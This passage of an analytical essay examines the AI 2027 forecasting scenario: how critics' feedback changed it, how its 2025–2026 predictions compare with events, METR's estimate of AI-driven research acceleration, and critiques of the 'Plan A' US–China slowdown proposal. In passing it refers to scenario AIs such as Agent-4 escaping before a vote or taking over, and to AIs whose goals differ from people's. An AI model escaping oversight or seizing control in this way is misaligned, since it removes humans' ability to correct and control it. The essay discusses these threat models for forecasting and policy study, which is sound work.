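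Buterin thinks people in the "race" ending are too helpless, and Harms thinks people in the "slowdown" ending are too fortunate. Adjusting one number wouldn't satisfy both critics, so the team would need to write a separate branch for each objection. The branch for Buterin could have several countries build strong defences before 2030, and the one for Harms could have Agent-4 escape before the vote.

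### What feedback can change

The changes that followed these criticisms ranged from a single point on a graph to an entirely new story.

| Change | Example | Effect on the original story |
|---|---|---|
| A corrected fact | On the website's graph, the horizon of the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 30 to 15 minutes | None |
| A moved parameter | Lifland's median from the time-horizon method went from August 2027 to November 2029 | None, although the story's date became less likely |
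| A new branch | The Centre for Future Generations gave Arms Race a second ending | Readers see another outcome of the same events |
| A new scenario | titotal wrote "Slopworld" | None, but readers can compare the two |

A changed parameter causes the most trouble for a story with specific dates. A team can rerun a model in an afternoon, but moving the plot by two years requires rethinking its politics. The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts without changing the plot, so anyone who reads only the story still sees the old date.

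A set of scenarios can accommodate disagreement among experts more easily than a single narrative can, since the Centre could keep both versions of its arms race. It had also chosen not to assign probabilities, so it never had to say which group of experts was more likely to be right.

### Where the process fails

Adding reviewers helps only if they can see the problem. Suppose each of 100 reviewers has a 5 percent chance of noticing a particular flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 99 percent. But if the flaw is an assumption that 90 of them share, only the other ten are likely to question it, and the chance falls to 40 percent.

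People who write AI scenarios often review one another's work. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the Centre for Future Generations' experts, and Zershaaneh Qureshi reviewed both projects. Tom Davidson, another of the Centre's experts, had built a model of AI progress that inspired many choices in AI 2027's models. The Centre also used AI 2027's computing forecast to set upper limits for its own estimates. Because of these links, the fact that both projects describe AI speeding up AI research before 2030 is not independent confirmation.

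The repairs to the timelines model did not change such shared assumptions. An AI safety researcher, commenting on the team's reply to titotal, gave a more than 50 percent chance that superintelligence needs at least one more technical breakthrough. Nobody knows how long a breakthrough takes, so including one in the model would make the range of dates much wider. Correcting the formula for research speed doesn't address this, because the model still assumes that extending the present trend leads to a superhuman coder.

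Readers may also mistake a list of reviewers for a list of supporters. The team thanks people for reviewing the text, which they can do and still reject its conclusions. titotal thought the scenario's apparent rigour helped it spread, and he mentioned its hundreds of reviewers, including Bengio. Marcus has said he read only a little of the draft, while the team says it sent him the whole website. Both can be true, and neither shows what he thought of the forecast.

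The team could fix this by letting reviewers publish short comments beside the scenario. When a climate scientist suggested something similar, Kokotajlo called it a good idea and said the team might do some version of it. A sentence from Marcus about the step he found least believable would be more useful to readers than his name alone.

The public record of changes is also incomplete. The AI Futures Project marks significant edits to its timelines write-up and has answered titotal point by point. But in June 2025 it put an updated model on its website without announcing it, and Lifland later apologised. It hasn't published a list of the objections to its drafts and what the writers did about them. The Centre for Future Generations describes how it sorted comments and gives a few examples, but doesn't publish a full list either.

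A log could be short. One entry could read: "June 2025, titotal. The formula for research speed gives impossible values for past years. Accepted. Median nine months later, story unchanged." The team would also need to record the objections it rejected and why, so that readers could judge whether it had dismissed a good one.

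## Comparing the narrative with events

Reviewers can point out what they find implausible in a story, but only later events can show whether they were right. By November 2026, 19 months after AI 2027 was published, people could compare its account of 2025, and much of its account of 2026, with what had happened.

### Grading a dated story

A grader starts by picking out the claims that could turn out false. For example, in AI 2027 the best AI scores 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and anyone can look up the real score. The story also describes companies training their AIs to follow a written list of rules. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that companies already did this when the story came out, so it deserves little credit as a prediction.

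Each claim also needs a resolution rule stating what will count, who will measure it and by when. In AI 2027, AIs in late 2025 no longer cause incidents as extreme as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, later did actually call itself "MechaHitler". A footnote excludes incidents that users provoke, but users had only partly provoked this one. Lifland and Kokotajlo list it as a potential counterexample and leave it unresolved. A rule for partly provoked incidents would have settled whether it counted.

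The grader should then distinguish errors about timing from errors about what happens. If an AI reaches a predicted score six months late, the narrative was too fast. If China never merges its AI projects, the narrative predicted an event that didn't happen, and changing its dates won't correct that. The published results should include both kinds of error alongside the correct predictions.

### The pace ratio

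For claims with numbers, the AI Futures Project calculates how fast events have moved relative to the story:

pace ratio = time the story took to reach today's level ÷ time that has really passed

Suppose an AI's time horizon doubles three times in 12 months in the story, at a steady rate, but only twice in reality. The story reaches two doublings at month eight, so the ratio is 8/12, or 67 percent. Counting doublings (two out of three) gives the same answer only because the story's rate is steady. If the story's three doublings took five, four and three months, it would reach the second at month nine, and the ratio would be 9/12, or 75 percent.

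The grader converts a ratio into a date by dividing the story's remaining time by the ratio. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and its takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, runs through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the story's pace, the takeoff would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from about December 2027 to mid-2029.

### The authors' grades

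The figure of 65 percent is the authors' own, from February 2026. They scored 15 predictions about 2025 in several categories.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
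| 80 percent time horizon in coding | A typical model run with a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 104% of that pace |
| Speedup of AI software research | Growing through 2025 | Well behind |
| Computing power | Growing quickly | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging all 15 gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged within each category first, which gave between 58 and 66 percent. They reasoned, sensibly, that computing power was going roughly as expected and that the real uncertainty was how capable an AI it would produce. But the result can range from 58 to 84 percent, depending on the averaging method.

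The choice of baseline matters as much. Time horizons grew at 104 percent of the pace in the table's model run, but at only 66 percent of the pace in the faulty curve that the website had displayed. A critic could reasonably judge the forecast against the faulty curve, because that is the one the team showed people.

Ratios over short periods are also unstable. From a valuation of $300 billion in April 2025, the leading company in the story took about two months to reach $500 billion and OpenAI took six, a ratio of about a third. Lifland later told readers of the newsletter Second Thoughts that valuation looked roughly on track and that revenue had moved further ahead.

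In the same discussion he explained that the speedup of software research scored only 17 percent mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting point. After AI 2027 came out, METR published a trial in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, and the team then lowered its estimate for early 2025. Suppose a story starts with a speedup of 1.2, but the true figure was 1.05 and rose to 1.2 by the end of the year. The pace ratio is then zero because reality has only reached the story's starting point, even though AI's contribution quadrupled from 0.05 to 0.2.

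In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace of events at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in AI 2027. Kokotajlo used 75 percent for his own forecast. At that pace, AI companies would have an "automated coder" in mid-2027, and at 60 percent they would have one in early 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This is a slightly lower bar than AI 2027's superhuman coder.

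The rise from 65 percent doesn't mean AI sped up by that much, because the team had also changed the list of metrics. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the slow SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025. There was a case for removing these, since older predictions are less useful for judging the current pace. But some of them were among the team's worst results, so it should publish the average with and without them.

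Projecting from a pace ratio also assumes that all later events in the narrative will be delayed in the same proportion. The team already doubted this in February because it expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future. After adjusting for that, it moved its projected takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The 2026 chapters

AI 2027 divides 2026 into three chapters, about coding, China and jobs. The grades below use what people knew by November 2026.

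| Claim | Record | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026: AI automates much of the coding at the leading company | The authors call this chapter "very on-point" | Mostly right |
| Early 2026: AI makes algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast | Probably a little less in May, and more by November | Slightly late, then ahead |
| Early 2026: the leading company can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet secure against AI agents | Probably wrong |
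| Mid-2026: China merges its AI projects | No sign of it by August | Wrong so far |
| Mid-2026: Chinese models are about six months behind | About seven months on one index | Right |
| Late 2026: AI takes some jobs, and junior programmers struggle | The story names no measure | Cannot be graded as written |
| Late 2026: 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | No known protest of that size | Open until 31 December |

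AI 2027's clearest miss is its prediction that the Chinese Communist Party would consolidate the country's AI projects and make computing power a top priority. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its team aren't China experts, but thinks it would probably have heard if this had happened. In the story, the merged project keeps DeepCent close behind OpenBrain. In reality, Chinese companies stayed about as close as predicted without merging, so the story may have been wrong about what a close race requires.

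The team's largest error was expecting AI to become a much more important issue to voters. The survey it chose to measure this showed no increase. The team reported the result but suspects that the survey was a poor choice, since AI seems to them far more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters nearly always have an explanation like this after a miss.

The claim about jobs is too vague to test. AI 2027 describes AI taking some jobs and creating others, as almost any new technology does, and says the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. A testable version would name a country, an age group, a job category and a percentage.

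The protest prediction is easier to check because it specifies a place and a size. Zvi's *AI #195* mentions a protest at Anthropic in November 2026, but Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so even a large crowd there wouldn't fulfill the prediction. Some numerical predictions also remain open until the end of the year, including a $2.5 trillion valuation for the leading company and an 80 percent time horizon of about three working weeks.

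### When the path changes

The race between AI companies has also been closer than the narrative predicted. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it in the story, whereas in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. One reader replied that different companies led at different things, and that the two hadn't said which company they thought was ahead.

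A pace ratio can't correct this, because the story's main decision depends on the size of OpenBrain's lead. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published Steven Veld's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which OpenBrain has two rivals only one month behind. If OpenBrain pauses for two months, both overtake it. A safety team that finds a problem in one company's AI also hasn't dealt with the other two companies' AIs, which may have different goals from one another as well as from people.

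This was better than changing a number in the original text, because graders still have AI 2027's original April 2025 forecast and readers can see how changing one assumption affects the scenario.

### Testing the progress multiplier

Most of the acceleration in AI 2027 comes from its progress multiplier, so evidence about the multiplier is more useful than another benchmark score. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff for 11 weeks.

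According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and calculated that this was five months ahead of AI 2027.

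The comparison depends on how one converts the figure. AI 2027's multiplier covers only algorithms, which the team estimates account for about half of AI progress. If AI sped up only that half, algorithms would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. The story's multiplier is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 4 in March 2027. By this rougher conversion, events are ahead of the story by only a month or two.

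METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere between 1.3 and 3. The same steps convert an acceleration of 1.3 to a multiplier of about 1.5, which the story reached in early 2026. They convert an acceleration of 3 to a multiplier of about 4.2, which the story reaches in March 2027. Reality could therefore be more than half a year behind the story or about four months ahead of it.

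Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations about the index. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks. In informal polls, employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

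Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the assessment "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. She still concluded, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much.

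Data from other companies support a picture of slower progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares AI 2027's curve with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that AIs manage much shorter tasks in real research than the curve implies. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than in AI 2027, so the gap widened. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable figures.

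METR and Naam could both be right. AI might be improving quickly at well-specified tasks, and speeding up researchers who divide their work into such tasks, while still failing at long, messy projects. That would fit AI 2027's account of 2026, in which people still run the research, but not its account of March 2027, by which time AIs handle projects that take a skilled person years.

### How the authors' forecasts moved

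The authors' own forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier during 2026.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

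Comparing the dates understates how much the forecasts changed, because they are for different milestones. Automating coding is easier than AGI, so a forecaster who expected AGI in 2028 and later expected only coding to be automated by 2029 had pushed their timeline back by more than a year. The authors also hadn't decided until August 2026 whether they were predicting actual dates or dates that assumed nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Since then, they have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

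The forecasts moved later mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers, partly in response to METR's trial. They began moving earlier again in April 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

In August the team added two methods to its extrapolation of time horizons. The first extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the team assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His final date was half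 a year earlier, partly because the full model lets AI speed up its own improvement along the way.

There is little evidence for the doubling time. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later, which would mean a doubling about every two months. But the first is a median for 30 heavy users of its coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

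The second new method extrapolates the relationship between AI capabilities and the leading company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on a capability index. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave nearly the same date and that the pace ratio agreed with them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pace ratio is itself calculated from time horizons, revenue and uplift. A mistake in measuring any of these could affect both the ratio and the method it seems to confirm.

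The latest update, on 10 November 2026, came five days after METR's assessment. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher, the milestone after the superhuman coder, would arrive before 2029. By the November update, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

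Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November. An observation that surprising means that either the model or the observation is wrong. The team mostly trusted METR's figure and kept only the simulated futures that matched it. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, but this estimate relies on a small share of the simulations from a model whose forecast had just failed. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The team warned readers that it had published quickly and might have made errors.

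In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought that anyone who had listened to the AI companies should have changed their minds months earlier.

### The record of the 2021 story

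Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster comes largely from *What 2026 looks like*, so judgments of its accuracy affect how much people trust its successor, *AI 2027*. Alexander praises the earlier scenario in *Introducing AI 2027* but lists three errors. It predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would learn to beat people at Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that largely did not happen.

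Counting from August 2021, the first two events happened in less than half the time they took in the story, and the third didn't happen, so an average wouldn't accurately describe any of them. The export controls also had little to do with the speed of AI research, so a grader should count the story's error about them as an error about politics.

Sceptical readers have asked whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found the story surprising. If they already expected chatbots, growing hype and a struggle over chips, Kokotajlo deserves credit for writing these expectations down clearly, but less for foresight. Nobody seems to have collected their forecasts at the time, so the question is now hard to answer.

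### How far early accuracy supports the later chapters

*Checking in on AI-2027*, the first outside check of AI 2027, found that nearly everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and described progress as about one month behind. But the scenario had covered only about four months by August, so a one-month delay means events were moving at about 80 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event predicted to happen after 21 months would happen after 26 months. The post also noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

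Many other people would have made similar predictions to AI 2027's for 2025. In a separate survey, forecasters expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88 percent by the end of 2025, and it reached 81. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. AI 2027 also overestimated the benchmark score and underestimated revenue, so its results for 2025 don't help much in deciding whether to trust it over other forecasts.

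People can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Lifland expects AGI sooner than the founders of the start-up Mechanize do, largely because they disagree about how much a high benchmark score reveals about an AI's ability to do real work.

The multiplier is more revealing, because forecasters disagreed about it beforehand. AI 2027 predicted 1.9 by the end of 2026. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. The AI 2027 team had also become more cautious since publication. If METR's estimate holds up, their original prediction was closer than their later forecasts.

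That would support the claim that AI research speeds up when AI does more of it, but it would provide little evidence about whether an AI like Agent-4 would be misaligned. A commenter on the *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* post observed that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. The theft of a model might stay secret for years, and the scenario's date for the committee's vote hasn't arrived yet.

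The authors have mostly graded themselves, although they publish their estimates in a spreadsheet that anyone can recalculate. They choose the metrics, estimate values that nobody can observe, such as the multiplier inside a company, and decide when a vague prediction has come true. Lifland and his colleagues concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views when setting their model's parameters. An outside grader could reduce the risk of bias by fixing the rules before the next results arrive. In the story, the multiplier rises from about 2 to 4 between December 2026 and March 2027, so the grader would need to decide now which company to measure, which index to use and how to separate AI's contribution from everything else.

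## Using scenarios to test and argue for policies

A government has to judge a policy before adopting it, and the AI Futures Project thinks stories about the future can help. It asks people with a proposal for handling advanced AI to try writing a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better, a test it calls "scenario scrutiny." If they can't, the proposal probably has a flaw.

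### How scenario scrutiny works

The writer first states the proposal precisely enough that readers can tell who does what, and when. They then insert it into a story they already find plausible and work out what happens next. At each step they check whether every actor is following its incentives, as the AI 2027 team did when writing its narrative. Finally, they change the assumptions and work through the story again. For example, giving AIs the right goals might be much harder than expected, the head of the leading company might secretly want to be a dictator, or AI might arrive so late that China has time to build its own chip industry.

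The team lists six kinds of weakness that writing a scenario about a policy can expose. The simplest is that the proposal is only a slogan. For example, someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI would have to say in the story which countries take part, how those countries vote and who can switch the AI off, and may find that they don't know.

Some proposals depend on a bad analogy. Governments might plan to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI because workers replaced by earlier machines eventually found new kinds of work. But if AI can do all office work, it can do the new office jobs too. The scenario writer then has to ask how many manual jobs are left, and how long AI researchers working around the clock will take to build robots that can do them.

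People may also fail to think about what happens after their policy succeeds. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI. The team quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It could hack China's AI projects, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence, or enjoy a year of fast growth before China caught up. People who favour such a strategy need to choose among these options to explain why winning matters.

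Proposals for international agreements often make optimistic assumptions. The countries that sign would otherwise be racing, so each will probably look for a way out. The team suggests asking whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that no actor could do better by changing its actions, given what the others are doing. If China could gain by cheating and doesn't, the writer needs to explain why.

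A proposal can also miss the main problem. The team's example is liability law, which makes AI companies pay for harm their products cause. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has to choose between keeping Agent-4 and falling behind DeepCent. The threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect that choice, because no one would sue OpenBrain if Agent-4 took over.

A supporter of liability could reply that they worry more about criminals misusing AI, in which case the courts would still be working. The team accepts this and suggests that supporters of such smaller measures write a story in which their measure matters, then ask how likely the story is and how far they had to depart from their usual expectations to write it.

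### The pause that needed equipment

The remaining weakness is inconsistency. The team found an inconsistency in its own draft, so the story includes a crash programme for verification technology before the United States and China agree to pause.

This programme has to start early enough for the equipment to be ready before the pause. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander says the devices for monitoring datacentres would take one to two years to prepare. A government that waited until it wanted the pause would therefore keep racing for another year or two. In the finished story, the president chooses a deal with China in 2029, so somebody has to start paying for the devices by 2027 or 2028, or sooner if inspectors need time to install them.

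In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that even this schedule is realistic. He notes that, by the team's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist and core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring is behind schedule or hasn't begun. Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimates that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new datacentre. Verification research is therefore fairly cheap to fund before anyone knows whether there will be an agreement to verify.

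### What Plan A recommends

The finished story is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. If nobody intervenes, its AI companies will build superintelligence in 2030. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner has five options, which Kokotajlo described to the law and policy site Lawfare:

- Plan D: race as fast as possible.
- Plan C: slow down by a few months for safety, but stay ahead of China.
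- Plan B: slow down and hold China back too, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes.
- Plan A: make a deal with China to develop AI slowly and openly.
- Plan S: shut AI development down.

Under Plan A, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones. According to Alexander, the team thinks the governments could find 98.5 percent of the existing chips, because most are in enormous datacentres that are hard to hide. Inspectors from both countries then monitor the datacentres.

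Companies can train new models only in datacentres where everything they do is published. Other datacentres serve customers, whose conversations stay private. The builders limit how much data can pass between the chips in these datacentres, so that training models there secretly is very inefficient. Publishing the research lets outside scientists look for dangerous methods and lets companies in other countries catch up, so that no single company or president controls all the most powerful AIs.

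AI keeps improving under the deal. By about 2035 it matches the best human professionals in nearly every field. The countries pause at that level while researchers, helped by these AIs, work out how to make smarter AI that is safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

Alexander gives several reasons for not going slower. Arms control agreements tend to break down, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after barely two years. A country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips might also build superintelligence in secret, although the team calculates that this would take more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, people would eventually be able to train a dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

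### A recommendation with low odds

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its authors assume that American leaders make wise choices, while every other country follows its own interests, even when that means trying to thwart the United States. This is a reasonable way to test a plan addressed to the American government, because anyone testing such a plan has to assume that the government will follow it, but shouldn't assume that other countries will cooperate.

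The authors don't expect governments to follow their advice. Friedman reports that they individually gave Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance, while Rodriguez and Cox give their range as 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it. According to Friedman, they also put the odds of the deal failing or being badly weakened in its first decade at about 48 percent, or about 6 percent a year. Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, but he recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

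Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised drafts for the team, thinks this mixture of advice and forecast confuses readers. In the story, for instance, people hand over control to AIs in 2040, soon after learning to trust them, and readers can't tell whether the authors want such a quick handover or merely think nothing slower is feasible. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says the authors would prefer a slower handover too. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, referred critics to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts from the realistic ones, but, as with AI 2027, people who read only the story will miss it.

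### How the team tested it

The main test was writing the story. The team worked out the consequences year by year, with more than a dozen supplements on the details, and considered what would happen if China cheated aggressively or regulators approved an unsafe AI. The team also took comments on drafts from people who disagreed with it, including Ngo and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought.

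It doesn't seem to have published a wargame of the finished plan. In one of the AI Futures games, the United States led an agreement of this kind and the humans won easily, but that game began with an unusually cautious and competent American government. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he hoped wargames would come next, because in a wargame someone is assigned to try to make the plan fail.

His example was the Battle of Midway in 1942. By his account, in one of the wargames Japanese commanders used to test their plan, the officer playing the Americans hid his fleet to the north and destroyed the Japanese fleet. The commanders dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and won in much the same way. A wargame of Plan A would be similarly unhelpful if the people who wrote the plan could reject any result they found unlikely.

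### Would both countries accept the deal?

Friedman objects that a story meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change on which the policy depends. The president in the story has to persuade Congress, the courts and several private companies, and then his successors have to keep the deal going. A deal that runs from 2029 to 2040 has to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036. If each new administration had an 80 percent chance of keeping it, there would be a 64 percent chance that both did.

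He also thinks there may be no terms both countries could accept. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Better inspections can't solve this, because they only show whether a country is keeping its promises.

The concessions are large. According to Davidson's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI computing power before the deal and China has 8 percent. By 2040 their shares are 35 and 20 percent. Alexander replies that China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. That explains why China might sign, but not why the United States would. The United States would have to fear losing control of AI enough to give up a tenfold advantage.

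Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, criticizes the plan for having no decision-making procedures. The plan describes in detail how each government would see what the other was doing. But the two governments would also need a way to decide whether a new training method was too dangerous, and a story can easily skip this by having everyone agree.

Friedman would start smaller, with crisis hotlines, limited inspections and shared tests for the most dangerous capabilities, and treat something like Plan A as a distant possibility. These steps would be easier to agree on, but if superintelligence is due in 2030, there may not be time to build trust gradually.

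### What happens if the deal breaks

Davidson's own objection is that Plan A could make a failed agreement more dangerous than no agreement. While the countries hold back AI research, they keep making chips. By 2033 the world has about 100 times as much AI computing power as in 2030, and by 2040 about 10,000 times as much. If the agreement collapses, everyone can race again with all those chips.

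Davidson says the team estimates that ten times as much computing power would make AI improve itself about five times as fast. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower figure of about three times. The table shows how long an intelligence explosion would take under each estimate, assuming it would have taken a year in 2030.

| Year the deal breaks | Three times as fast per tenfold increase | Five times as fast per tenfold increase |
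|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 4 or 5 days | 14 hours |

The team's answer is mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal breaks down, each country can destroy the other's new datacentres, which would return both countries to the computing power they had at the start. The datacentres would have kill switches. As a cruder safeguard, the United States could build its datacentres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China could build its own in Canada.

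Davidson doubts that either government would use this power. Fear of retaliation would stop China from destroying American datacentres, even after it had caught the United States cheating, just as it stops countries from attacking in a nuclear standoff. China would also lose more computing power relative to its rival, because the United States would still have the larger stock of chips from before the deal. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

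Davidson suggests limiting chips first and letting algorithms improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could switch to Plan A by building more datacentres, whereas a government that had already built them would be very reluctant to tear them down. One drawback is that better algorithms are easier to steal than chips. Another is that AIs with more computing power can be designed to reason in readable English, which may make them safer. He isn't sure which approach is better, but his argument for choosing the more reversible one is strong while so much is unknown.

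### The economics

Plan A is called a slowdown, but its economy grows faster than any in history. Growth reaches about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and governments then limit it to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and everyone receives a share of the proceeds.

Kokotajlo argues that machines will be able to do almost any job more cheaply than people, and that factories can make more of them quickly. If machines do 1 percent as much work as people and their number doubles every year, then after seven years they will do 28 percent more work than people. From then on, the economy will grow roughly as fast as the number of machines. Today's economy grows 3 or 4 percent a year, and at 3 percent it takes about 23 years to double.

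Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, thinks this argument is weak even if one accepts the technology. He suggests that an absurd key premise is a reason to dismiss a whole scenario, much as a jury may disregard all the testimony of a witness who lied about one thing. Zvi also finds the growth figures too optimistic, though not crazy, and thinks the recommendations would still hold if the boom were much slower.

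The growth argument is weakest where it assumes that machines can replace people at practically everything. Doubling a factory's robots won't double its output if it still has to wait two years for a building permit or a power line. But Pethokoukis's rule goes too far, because some parts of the plan, such as having inspectors count chips, could work just as well in an economy growing 4 percent a year.

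Other parts do depend on it. The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to a complete shutdown partly because it thinks people will tolerate a long agreement only if they keep getting richer under it. If growth were closer to today's, the payments would be small and that advantage would shrink. The group already says that a shutdown might be the better plan.

### One policy in several futures

The AI Futures Project compares a successful scenario to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. A client shouldn't award the contract just because a blueprint exists, but can reject a firm that has none. Similarly, a policy that works in one story has met only a minimum standard, since the story was chosen by a writer who already wants the policy to succeed.

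Readers of Astral Codex Ten have asked how Plan A would do if AI progress slowed. Vitalik Buterin raises the same problem in a comment that Zvi quotes. He would side with the plan's opponents if he were sure AI was an ordinary technology, and would be closer to its supporters if he were sure superintelligence was coming in 2030. He doesn't know which is true, so he favours better protection against pandemics and more secure software, which would be worth having either way.

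The table compares Plan A with Buterin's defences in three futures. The scores are invented and measure how much better or worse each policy is than doing nothing.

| Policy | Superintelligence is near and the deal lasts | Superintelligence is near and the deal breaks in 2033 | AI progress stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | +10: researchers have time to make AI safe | −4: the race restarts with 100 times the computing power | −3: costly restrictions prevent little harm |
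| Defences alone | +1: some protection, but not against a hostile superintelligence | +1: the same | +2: fewer pandemics and cyberattacks |

Someone who read only a story about the first future would choose Plan A. If the three futures have chances of 40, 30 and 30 percent, Plan A still wins, averaging 1.9 against 1.3 for the defences. If the chances are 20, 20 and 60 percent, Plan A averages −0.6 and the defences 1.6. An official using the government scenario sets would consider all three columns, but would still need the probabilities from elsewhere.

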